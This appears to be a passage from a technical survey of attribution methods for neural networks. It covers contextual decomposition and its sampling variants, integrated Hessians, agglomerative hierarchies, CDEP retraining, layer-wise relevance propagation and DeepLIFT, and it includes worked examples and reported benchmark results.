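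Even the strictest rule for products does not keep γ out of β because, as Jin and colleagues pointed out, γ also enters through the formula that divides a tanh or sigmoid between them. The version of CD for convolutional networks removes γ from that formula, but it splits each bias in proportion to the sizes of β and γ, so γ still affects β.

To make the subtraction of scores a clean measure of interaction, Jin and colleagues want a phrase p to have the same score in any two sentences that contain it. They define the context-independent importance of a phrase as

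φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x \ p) | x contains p ]

where s is the network's score for a class, x \ p is the sentence with the phrase masked, and E is the average over sentences. This is leave-one-out, averaged over every context in which the phrase might occur.

Most longer phrases are too rare for such an average, so in practice Jin and colleagues vary only the N words next to the phrase, using a language model to supply replacements. More distant words stay in place, so in a long sentence the score still depends on them.

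Their simpler algorithm, sampling and occlusion (SOC), has three steps:

1. Mask the N words around the phrase and have the language model fill the gaps K times.
2. Run the classifier on each new sentence, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
3. Average the K differences.

To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", SOC can use a language model to resample one word on each side, which might give "was very good" and "is very dull". If "very" raises the classifier's score from 2 to 2.6 in the first case and lowers it from −2 to −2.6 in the second, its average effect is zero. SOC needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any architecture.

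Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It runs the network on the sampled sentences and records the input h to every nonlinear function. It then carries β forward from the phrase as CD does, but at each nonlinear function σ it computes

β′ = average over the recorded h of [ σ(h) − σ(h − β) ]

For example, suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh, and the other words contribute −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in three different sentences. CD credits the phrase with 0.843, 0.762 and 0.602, respectively. SCD, using those three sentences as its sample, credits it with 0.710 in each.

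SCD treats a product of two activations in the same way, as the average of (β₁ + γ₁) ⊙ (β₂ + γ₂) − γ₁ ⊙ γ₂. Multiplied out, this is

β₁ ⊙ β₂ + β₁ ⊙ (average γ₂) + (average γ₁) ⊙ β₂

so SCD reverses CD's original rule. The mixed products now go to the phrase, but with a typical context in place of the actual one. In the small function, if each input averages zero across contexts, the scores are 2 and 0 and the interaction is 6, as in original CD. If the averages happen to equal the actual values, the scores are 8 and 6 and the interaction is −6, as in leave-one-out. The measured interaction therefore depends on which contexts the language model considers likely.

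### Tests on LSTMs and BERT

Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms on single-layer LSTMs and on BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They used SST, Yelp and TACRED, a dataset for identifying how two entities in a sentence are related, for example as siblings. For each phrase, they drew 20 samples of ten neighbouring words. BERT classified 92% of SST sentences correctly, and the LSTM 82%.

SCD decomposes only part of BERT. Jin and colleagues did not decompose the softmax, so SCD never divides an attention weight between the phrase and the rest of the input. For short phrases, they also left the divisor in layer normalization undecomposed, assuming that a few words hardly change it, and found that this improved the results. SOC avoids both problems because it doesn't decompose the network's internal computations.

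The table shows BERT's results on the same correlation tests as before, against a linear model for words and human labels for phrases.

| Method | Words, SST | Phrases, SST | Words, Yelp | Words, TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients combined with Shapley values | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
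| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| CD, convolutional version | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average over training sentences | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

CD did badly on BERT, where sampling more than doubled its correlation on SST words. The gain was smaller on the LSTMs. For SST words, CD reached a correlation of 0.62 and both new methods reached 0.72, while for Yelp words the three were within 0.04 of one another. The new methods also worked on the LSTM that Jin and colleagues had trained to misread isolated words, with correlations above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

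The word test favours SCD and SOC by design, because context-independent scores and linear model coefficients both assign one number to each word. Results for the method that averages over real training sentences, without a language model, support this suspicion. It had the highest word correlation on all three LSTMs and on BERT for Yelp. It did worse on phrases, which often don't recur in the data.

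To test whether averaging alone explains the gap, Jin and colleagues averaged every method's scores for a word or phrase over the 2,210 SST test sentences and recomputed the correlations. On BERT, CD's correlation for words rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while SOC's stayed at 0.63. So averaging the final scores doesn't close the gap, although many words probably appear too rarely in 2,210 sentences for averaging to have much effect.

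SOC did less well on a test that doesn't reward context independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of words from movie reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for its original answer fell. The average drop was 0.110 with SOC's scores, between 0.090 and 0.135 with five other existing methods, and 0.328 with Chen and colleagues' own method.

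### Is context independence desirable?

Deleting words tests what they did in one particular sentence, which SOC's word scores aren't meant to measure. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes theirs a global explanation problem, about the model's average behaviour. In the earlier example, "cold" counted against the soup in one review and in favour of the beer in another. If the language model replaces "soup" and "beer", "cold" receives much the same score in both reviews, and neither score explains the network's prediction for that review. Leave-one-out is better for finding out why the network classified the soup review as negative.

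Context independence helps in finding patterns that a network applies across many inputs. Jin and colleagues extracted a pattern from the TACRED LSTM that CD had missed, in which "a sister" followed by a person's name signals that two people are siblings. On their project page, they call context independence "a natural fit" for this use.

They also argue that global scores can explain a single prediction if they are arranged in a hierarchy, from words to phrases to the whole sentence. This is a reasonable defence, at least for SOC, because longer phrases have fewer neighbouring words to replace, and the full sentence has none. The scores at the top of the hierarchy therefore describe the actual sentence, while those at the bottom describe what its words usually do. A reader who looks only at the word scores would miss this difference.

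### Integrated Hessians and other interaction indices

Interaction indices score pairs of inputs directly, without subtracting the scores of parts from the score of a whole. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own output. The score of input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second round can ask how much input j contributed to it. For two different inputs, the result is

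Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ uv · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + uv(x − x′)) du dv

The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, hence the name integrated Hessians. These derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLUs, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining.

In one example, a transformer judged "this movie was not bad" positive and a convolutional network judged it negative. The scores showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the transformer, and mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network.

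The scores for all pairs, including each input paired with itself, sum to f(x) − f(x′). As with β and γ, however, a correct total doesn't guarantee that the credit is divided correctly. For x₁ + x₁·x₂, the method gives Γ₁₁ = 3.5, Γ₂₂ = 1.5 and Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = 1.5. These sum to 8, but Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ together capture only 3 of the 6 units of interaction, and Γ₂₂ gives x₂ an individual effect of 1.5 when it has none. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. To address it, they hold xᵢ fixed and measure how its score changes as the other inputs are switched on. With integrated gradients as the underlying score, x₁ then has an individual effect of 2, x₂ has none, and 3 units of each input's score come from the other input's presence. The Shapley–Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to groups of inputs, also separates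 the individual effect of 2 from the interaction of 6, but computing it exactly is infeasible for long inputs.

Janizek and colleagues compared their method, Integrated Hessians, with the feed-forward version of CD on simulated data in which the correct answer was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured its error. Integrated Hessians found the important interactions faster than CD for all five types of interaction they tried, and did as well as the Shapley-based indices with much less computation.

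Indices of this kind can also pair words that are far apart. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticize CD's successors, including Jin and colleagues' work, for combining only neighbouring words, since attention can connect any two positions. Their hierarchies for BERT did better in word-removal tests when distant words could combine. However, CD's arithmetic does not require the source to be a continuous phrase, because it counts each word as either inside or outside the source.

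Interaction indices also depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small LSTMs to recognize correctly nested brackets and checked how highly each index ranked the interaction between matching brackets. A score of 1 means the index always ranked that interaction first, and chance is about 0.5. With a baseline of zeros, integrated Hessians scored 0.59 and the Shapley interaction index 0.56. With a baseline that replaced every bracket with one of the other type, they scored 0.84 and 1.00. That baseline has no obvious equivalent for ordinary sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema also compared interactions in RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with grammatical links between words. In that test, the zero baseline gave some of the best results, although it had scored near chance on brackets.

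## Convolutional layers and the grouping of pixels and words

A convolutional network has no gates, so contextual decomposition (CD) has no mixed products to sort, as it does in LSTMs. To score a patch, CD splits the image into β, which contains only the patch's pixels, and γ, which contains the rest, and passes both through the network layer by layer. The remaining choices are how to handle the biases, the ReLU and max-pooling. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh et al.) gives one rule for each type of layer.

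### The rules for each layer

**Convolutions and fully connected layers.** The weights act on β and γ separately, and the two parts share the bias b in proportion to their sizes:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

For example, if Wβ = 3, Wγ = −1 and b = 0.8, the patch receives three quarters of the bias. This gives β′ = 3.6 and γ′ = −0.8, which sum to the true value of 2.8.

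In max-pooling, the network keeps the largest total (β + γ) in each neighbourhood, and CD keeps the β and γ from that position. Suppose one position has β = 5 and γ = −4, and its neighbour has β = 1 and γ = 2. The neighbour has the larger total, 3 against 1, so CD keeps β = 1 and γ = 2. Taking the largest β and the largest γ separately would give 5 and 2, which sum to 7 instead of 3.

**ReLU.** β passes through the function by itself, and γ is whatever remains of the true output:

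β′ = max(0, β)

γ′ = max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β)

**Dropout.** These layers switch off random activations during training. They only multiply by constants, so CD applies them to each part separately.

Scoring one patch takes about as much computation as running the network once. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2019) released code that often works unchanged on common image networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, although unusual layers may need their own rules.

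### Why the LSTM rules failed on deep networks

Singh and colleagues first tried to reuse the LSTM rules. They left the biases out of β and split each ReLU's output by averaging over all orders, as the original method does for tanh. This did not work well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they replaced both rules with the ones above.

The two ReLU rules differ most when β and γ have opposite signs. With β = 2 and γ = −3, the total is −1 and the output is 0. If β comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and γ then lowers it to 0. If γ comes first, the output stays at 0. Averaging over both orders therefore gives 1 for β and −1 for γ, while the new rule gives 2 and −2.

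| β and γ before the ReLU | True output | Average over orders | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −3 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 2 and −2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 and −2 |
| −3 and 2 | 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The last row shows a drawback of the new rule. Without the patch, this unit would output 2. The patch switches it off but receives no negative score for doing so.

Singh and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on a few photographs. Splitting the biases made the heat maps less noisy. The new ReLU rule kept scores from becoming unrealistically large in areas that should not have affected the decision. With both changes, the maps looked sensible and the scores had reasonable sizes. Neither change had much effect on the smaller networks for SST and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

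This evidence is entirely visual, but the extreme scores were a real defect, and they may have a mathematical explanation. In an LSTM, tanh and the sigmoid limit the size of each share at every step, but a ReLU has no upper limit, so large positive and negative parts can grow over many layers while their sum stays moderate. The new rule doesn't prevent this at a single ReLU, where its parts can be larger than the old rule's. But without biases and max-pooling, the new rule's β would be exactly the network's response to an image containing only the patch, and such responses usually stay within a normal range.

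CD for convolutional networks is therefore close to build-up, Singh and colleagues' name for feeding in the source alone. They compared the two methods in VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and found similar activations in the early layers but clear differences in later ones. Jin and colleagues' objection about context still applies, because the rest of the image affects β through both max-pooling and the bias shares.

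CD did well in a simulation with a known answer, which Singh and colleagues describe in their 2021 review. They generated random signals and labelled each one by whether the strength of one particular frequency was above its median. They then trained a three-layer network on the signals and attached an inverse Fourier transform to its input, so that attribution methods could score frequencies instead of raw values. Over 500 simulated datasets, CD gave the highest score to the wrong frequency 0.4% of the time. The error rates were 3.6% for DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a reference input, 4.0% for a Shapley-based method and 4.2% for integrated gradients. Only one frequency determined the label, so the simulation did not test interactions. Janizek and colleagues' simulation did, and CD did worse in it than integrated Hessians.

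### Networks that read words letter by letter

The unrepaired rules can still work in a shallow network. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) independently developed nearly the same extension in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*. Their network has a single convolutional layer, with filters that cover one to six characters, and predicts grammatical features such as gender, number and tense from a word's spelling. They counted the bias as part of γ and averaged the ReLU over all orders of its three inputs, β, γ and the bias.

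They first checked the method by adding an artificial character to the start of Spanish words, with probability p for singular words and 1 − p for plural words. At p = 1, the character appeared in every singular word and no plural ones, and CD gave it the highest score in every singular word tested. As p fell towards 0.5, where the character carried no information, CD shifted credit to other characters, including the real endings. As in Arras and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, the right scores were known in advance, at least for p = 1 and p = 0.5.

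Godin and colleagues then compared the scores with segments that linguists had marked by hand in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words. In the Spanish adjective "económicas", for example, the "a" marks the feminine and the "s" the plural. They ranked all runs of neighbouring characters the same length as the marked segment by score. The marked segment was among the top two in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the network was convolutional or a bidirectional LSTM. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, since two random guesses at one letter in a seven-letter word would succeed 29% of the time.

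Disagreements between CD's ranking and the marked ending are hard to interpret. In the Swedish plural "kronor", the marked ending is "or". CD ranked this pair of letters highest for the convolutional network, but it ranked "k" and "r" highest for the LSTM. The LSTM may have relied on a combination of stem and ending, as Godin and colleagues conclude, or CD may have misdescribed the LSTM.

Godin and colleagues also looked at how the convolutional network handles exceptions. A final "a" often marks a feminine word in Spanish, but "gusta" ("likes") is a verb and has no gender. CD gave the ending a positive score for "feminine" and the stem "gust" a negative one, and the network classified the word correctly. To see whether this was typical, they collected 243 words that end in "a" but are not feminine. The network had wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine. The strongest positive scores did not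 differ between the 44 misclassified words and the other 199, while the strongest negative scores differed with a p-value of 0.07. Godin and colleagues conclude that the network avoids the error when it finds enough negative evidence, which is plausible but only weakly supported by that p-value.

### Growing patches and phrases

CD scores any group of pixels or words, but someone still has to choose the groups. A 20-word sentence has 210 continuous phrases, and a photograph has far more possible patches than anyone could inspect. Singh and colleagues' solution, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), builds a hierarchy of groups automatically:

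1. Score every word or pixel by itself and put the scores in a queue.
2. Take the highest-scoring groups from the queue and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or pixel, in every possible way.
4. Rank each extended group by how much its CD score exceeds that of the group it grew from, add it to the queue, and return to step 2.

For text, the process stops when the hierarchy contains every word. For images, it stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the remaining groups then merge one by one. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues started from small blocks of pixels to save time.

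They call the quantity in step 4 an interaction score, but it differs from the interaction defined earlier for "not good", because their pseudocode does not subtract the score of the added word or pixel. Suppose a patch scores 2, a neighbouring pixel scores 1 and the two together score 3.2. The quantity in step 4 is then 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, while the interaction is 3.2 − 2 − 1 = 0.2. A group can therefore grow because its neighbour has a high score by itself.

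In one example, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative movie review as positive. ACD found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a negative one about the cast's inability to lift the film "out of the ordinary", both with sensible scores. The score became wrongly positive only when ACD merged the two phrases, so the error seemed to come from how the network combined them.

ACD can also summarize many reviews. When its scores were averaged over the SST validation set, the most positive five-word phrases, counting punctuation, included "a pretty amazing accomplishment." Among the most negative single words was "sleep", which makes sense for movie reviews but not for language in general.

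The best-known image example is a photograph of a hockey player that VGG-16 correctly labelled "puck". ACD found one patch around the puck and another around the player's skates. Neither patch alone scored clearly higher for "puck" than for the network's other top predictions, but the merged patch did. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to treat skates as strong supporting evidence for a puck. That would help on ImageNet, where the two probably often appear together, but could cause errors elsewhere. This is only one image, and the inference relies on CD describing the network's behaviour accurately. Painting out the skates and running the network again would test it directly.

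### Do the hierarchies help people?

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own institution who had all taken a machine learning class. The students compared an accurate network with a weakened copy and tried to identify the accurate one from explanations of two predictions. Each network was right about one of the two, so the students couldn't just choose the one that gave the correct answer.

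To weaken a network, Singh and colleagues shuffled 25% of its weights for SST and MNIST, and 0.8% for ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST, from 97.7% to 79.6% on MNIST and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each combination of dataset and method. The other methods were CD without a hierarchy, integrated gradients and occlusion.

On SST, only ACD and plain CD led to better choices than guessing. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion but not significantly better than plain CD, so the hierarchy had no proven benefit. On MNIST, all methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, ACD was the only method that beat guessing, but its advantage over the others was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. The 2021 review repeats the ImageNet result without mentioning these p-values.

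In a second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. ACD had an average rank of about 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 was best, and ranked significantly higher than every other method on ImageNet and SST. However, trust is a poor measure of faithfulness, because an explanation that highlights the right object will make a network look trustworthy even if the network didn't use that object. Choosing the better network is a more useful test, because an explanation can help only if it reveals a difference between the networks. With eleven students and the same examples repeated for all four methods, the study was too small to be conclusive for images.

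### Stability under attack

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly to change the network's answer. Singh and colleagues used five such attacks on MNIST digits and checked whether ACD built similar hierarchies before and after. They ranked the pixels by when each joined the hierarchy and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation over 100 predictions ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across the five attacks. When they replaced CD scores with occlusion scores in the same algorithm, the averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.26.

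The result shows that CD produces much steadier hierarchies than occlusion. This is useful because an explanation is hard to rely on if tiny changes to an image change it completely. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that the hierarchy captures fundamental features of the image and is "largely immune" to the noise that attacks exploit.

But that noise changed the network's answer, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should reflect that change somewhere. A method that ignored the network and ranked pixels by their distance from the centre would have a correlation of 1. The test also compares only the order in which pixels join, so the scores could change greatly without affecting the result. Stability is therefore evidence that the scores aren't erratic, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

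### Retraining a network with its own scores

If CD shows that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, the same score can be used to correct it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = prediction error + λ · Σ |β(S) − target(S)|

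Here S is a group of inputs, β(S) is its CD score converted to a probability scale, and λ sets the penalty's strength. To make the network ignore a group, the user sets that group's target to zero. The user can also penalize single pixels without penalizing larger groups, which a method that scores only individual inputs can't do.

CDEP also takes less computation than penalizing gradients. Training requires the gradient of the loss, so adding a penalty on gradients to the loss requires the gradient of a gradient. CD scores come from a forward pass, so ordinary training methods suffice, and the early layers can stay fixed.

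The main test used a skin cancer dataset in which about half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contain a coloured patch such as a plaster, so a network can score well by detecting patches. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by colour and set their target to zero. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88, so about half of the small gain did not require an attribution method.

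The other tests used artificial clues that were reliable in training but not in the test data:

| Misleading clue | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a digit | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Grey square in a corner of a digit image | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Planted words in movie reviews | 56.6% | not reported | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" in movie reviews | 57.8% | not reported | 68.2% |
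| "he" or "she" in movie reviews | 64.2% | not reported | 78.0% |

The colour test shows the value of scoring groups. A single pixel reveals a digit's colour but not its shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalized the scores of single pixels. This raised accuracy to 31%, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing but still poor for such simple images. The simpler gradient penalty did at least as well on the grey squares, where the misleading region is easy to mark.

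Rieger and colleagues also used the penalty to increase an input's importance. They trained networks to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and encouraged them to use race and its interactions with other attributes. Among people who did not reoffend, the share recommended for incarceration fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, with no loss of accuracy. When they instead hid race from the network, the shares were 44% and 23%.

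These gains would support CD as an attribution method if they came from correctly measuring the network's use of the clue. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), casts doubt on this. They repeated the grey-square test with correct markings of the square and with arbitrary markings. Correct markings raised CDEP's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points and arbitrary ones by 17.8, while the gradient penalty's gains were 19.9 and 3.3 points. On similar images of clothing, CDEP's gains were 18.4 and 12.2 points. Much of CDEP's benefit therefore seems to come from a general effect of the penalty on training, and Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails this sanity check.

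The ReLU rule also leaves a loophole. In the last row of the ReLU table, the patch switches off a unit even though the unit's β is zero. A network could use a patch this way without any penalty at that unit, though it is unknown whether trained networks do.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) tested CDEP on a harder version of the grey-square test, in which the misleading clue fills half of the image. CDEP's accuracy was only 14.5%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary training and 72.5% for the gradient penalty. Combining the gradient penalty with training on deliberately altered clues raised accuracy to 96.9%.

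On the skin cancer images, they used a small network without pretraining, whereas Rieger and colleagues started from VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. They suggest that this and the different measures of success may explain CDEP's weaker results. CDEP raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 72.1%, which suggests that the network relied less on patches. But accuracy on cancerous images fell from 79.6% to 62.2%, so the retrained network missed many more cancers.

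## Passing the output score backwards through convolutional and recurrent networks

Contextual decomposition (CD) follows one phrase or patch forward through the network, so scoring every word or pixel takes many runs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from one output score, usually a logit. It divides that score among the activations in the layer below, then divides each share among the activations in the next layer down, and so on to the inputs. A single backward pass therefore scores every input.

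Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by the requirement that the scores in every layer sum to the output f(x), not by a formula. They note that this requirement alone still allows meaningless scores, such as a division that gives every input the same sign as the output, so that no input could ever count against a prediction.

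### The basic rules

In a linear layer, neuron j receives zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The basic rule divides the neuron's score Rⱼ in proportion to the terms of this sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The bias receives the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the score, which is not passed back further because a bias has no inputs. The score passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU or tanh (the identity rule). The function still affects the score indirectly, because it determines the size of the activation and therefore the activation's share of the score from the layer above. For max-pooling, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) assigns the whole score to the largest activation in the pool.

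A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the steps:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

f = 3h₁ − h₂

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and the output is 6 − 3 = 3.

1. The output is the sum of 6 from h₁ and −3 from h₂, so these are their scores.
2. The input to h₁ is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Scaled up so that they sum to 6, the three terms give 12 to x₁, −3 to x₂ and −3 to the bias.
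3. The input to h₂ is 2 + 1 = 3. Scaled to sum to −3, the terms give −2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂.
4. In total, x₁ scores 10, x₂ scores −4 and the bias scores −3.

The three scores sum to the output, 3, but the two inputs' scores alone sum to 6. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) describes an option that divides the bias's score equally among the inputs, which would give them 8.5 and −5.5 here. By default, the score stays with the bias.

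The basic rule becomes unstable when large terms nearly cancel. If a neuron with a score of 1 receives 10 and −9.9, its inputs score 100 and −99. To keep the denominator away from zero, the ε-rule adds a small constant ε to it, with the same sign as zⱼ. With ε = 0.1, the scores fall to 50 and −49.5. They now sum to 0.5 because the constant has absorbed half of the score.

### When LRP is only gradient times input

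In the small network, the slopes of f are 5 and −4, so gradient times input also gives 10 and −4. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved that the two methods always agree in ReLU networks if LRP uses the basic rule, with biases in the denominators and no ε. Each hidden activation cancels because it appears once in a numerator, when the unit receives its score from above, and once in a denominator, when the unit passes the score on. This leaves the input multiplied by the weights along each path, and the product of those weights is the gradient along that path. Inactive units receive nothing under either method.

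LRP then misses the same contributions as gradient times input. For the earlier function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to x. But the two methods differ in networks with tanh, sigmoids or products, and wherever LRP uses other rules.

Convolutional layers usually get other rules, because positive and negative terms cancel often there and the basic rule makes the scores unstable. Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule divides the positive and negative terms separately:

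Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, the signs + and − denote its positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of those parts, including the bias. With α = 1 and β = 0, only inputs that contributed positively to the neuron receive credit. The terms in each denominator share a sign and cannot cancel, so the rule needs no ε.

Practitioners often mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses the ε-rule for the final fully connected layer and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below it. If the small network uses the basic rule at the output and the positive rule below it, x₁ gets a score of 4, x₂ gets −1 and the bias gets none.

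The positive rule ignores evidence against a neuron. In the example, x₂ lowered h₁ from 3 to 2 but gets no score for it. This may partly explain why *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP's explanations did not discriminate between classes. A positive rule tends to send the score to the same strongly active inputs, whichever class the backward pass starts from.

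### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them. They treat a neuron's score Rⱼ as a function of the activations below it, look for a nearby "root point" x̃ at which that function is zero, and approximate the function by its slope there:

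Rᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ (x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The root point works like a baseline, but each neuron has its own. The rule depends on where we look for the root point. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root divides the score in proportion to the squared weights. For h₁, with weights 2 and −1, x₁ would get four fifths and x₂ one fifth, whatever their values. If the inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU, a restricted search gives the positive rule.

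Montavon and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no positive biases, the resulting scores are never negative and sum to the output. For deeper networks, they use a simple model to approximate how a neuron's score depends on the activations in the layer below. The derivation still requires choosing a root point, but that choice is easier to argue about than an arbitrary choice of rule.

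### DeepLIFT: explaining a difference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which captures contributions that gradients miss by comparing two runs of the network. DeepLIFT records every activation on the actual input and on a neutral reference input, and explains only the difference Δ between the two. Biases cancel in the subtraction, so they receive no attribution.

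DeepLIFT computes a multiplier for each connection by dividing the input's contribution by the input's Δ, its difference from the reference value. Multipliers combine across layers like derivatives in the chain rule. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a nonlinear function, the "Rescale" rule uses Δoutput/Δinput, the average slope between the reference and the actual value.

In 1 − max(0, 1 − x), moving x from a reference of 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of ½, even though the slope at x = 2 is zero, and assigns x the full output difference of 1. DeepLIFT also avoids jumps in the score. For a ReLU that switches on at x = 10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0 just below that point and just over 10 just above it, with −10 going to the bias, while DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly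 from zero.

When a network uses a ReLU to compute min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, Rescale still fails because, like integrated gradients, it gives all the credit to the smaller number. A second rule, RevealCancel, separates a neuron's inputs into positive and negative contributions and averages each group's effect on the output over the two orders of adding the groups. For min(x₁, x₂), it gives each number half the credit. CD uses the same formula for tanh, but its two groups are the phrase and the rest of the text.

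The small network outputs 0 on the zero reference input, so the total to be explained is 3 for all of the following scores.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule (gradient times input) | 10 | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, positive rule below the output | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 6 | −3 | none | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 5.5 | −2.5 | none | 3 |

The RevealCancel scores equal the Shapley values here, though in larger networks they only approximate them.

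Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on images of digits by erasing up to 20% of the pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. RevealCancel worked best for selecting the pixels. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, which suggests that flat slopes and sudden jumps rarely matter on such images. In simulated DNA, where the network had to detect two patterns occurring together, Rescale and the gradient methods sometimes gave one of the patterns no credit. RevealCancel corrected this in the fully connected layer but added noise in the convolutional ones, where Rescale worked better.

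DeepLIFT's scores depend on the reference, as integrated gradients' scores depend on the baseline. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over many references.

### Dividing a product between gate and signal

The rules so far divide a score among the terms of a sum. In an LSTM, the score also has to pass through products of a gate and a signal, such as f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ and i ⊙ g. Conservation requires only that the gate's share and the signal's share add up to the score assigned to their product.

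The single-cell example from the CD derivation had an old memory of 0.2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.4, so the new memory was 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. If the new memory has a score of 1, the rule for sums gives 0.36 to the first product and 0.64 to the second. Two simple rules then divide each product:

| Rule | Old memory | Forget gate | Candidate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
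| Signal takes all | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Equal split | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed the first rule in 2017. They argue that the score reaching the product already reflects the gate's effect. If the forget gate were 0.45 instead of 0.9, the first product would be 0.09 instead of 0.18, and the old memory would receive 0.22 instead of 0.36. Giving the gate a share of the score as well would then count its effect twice.

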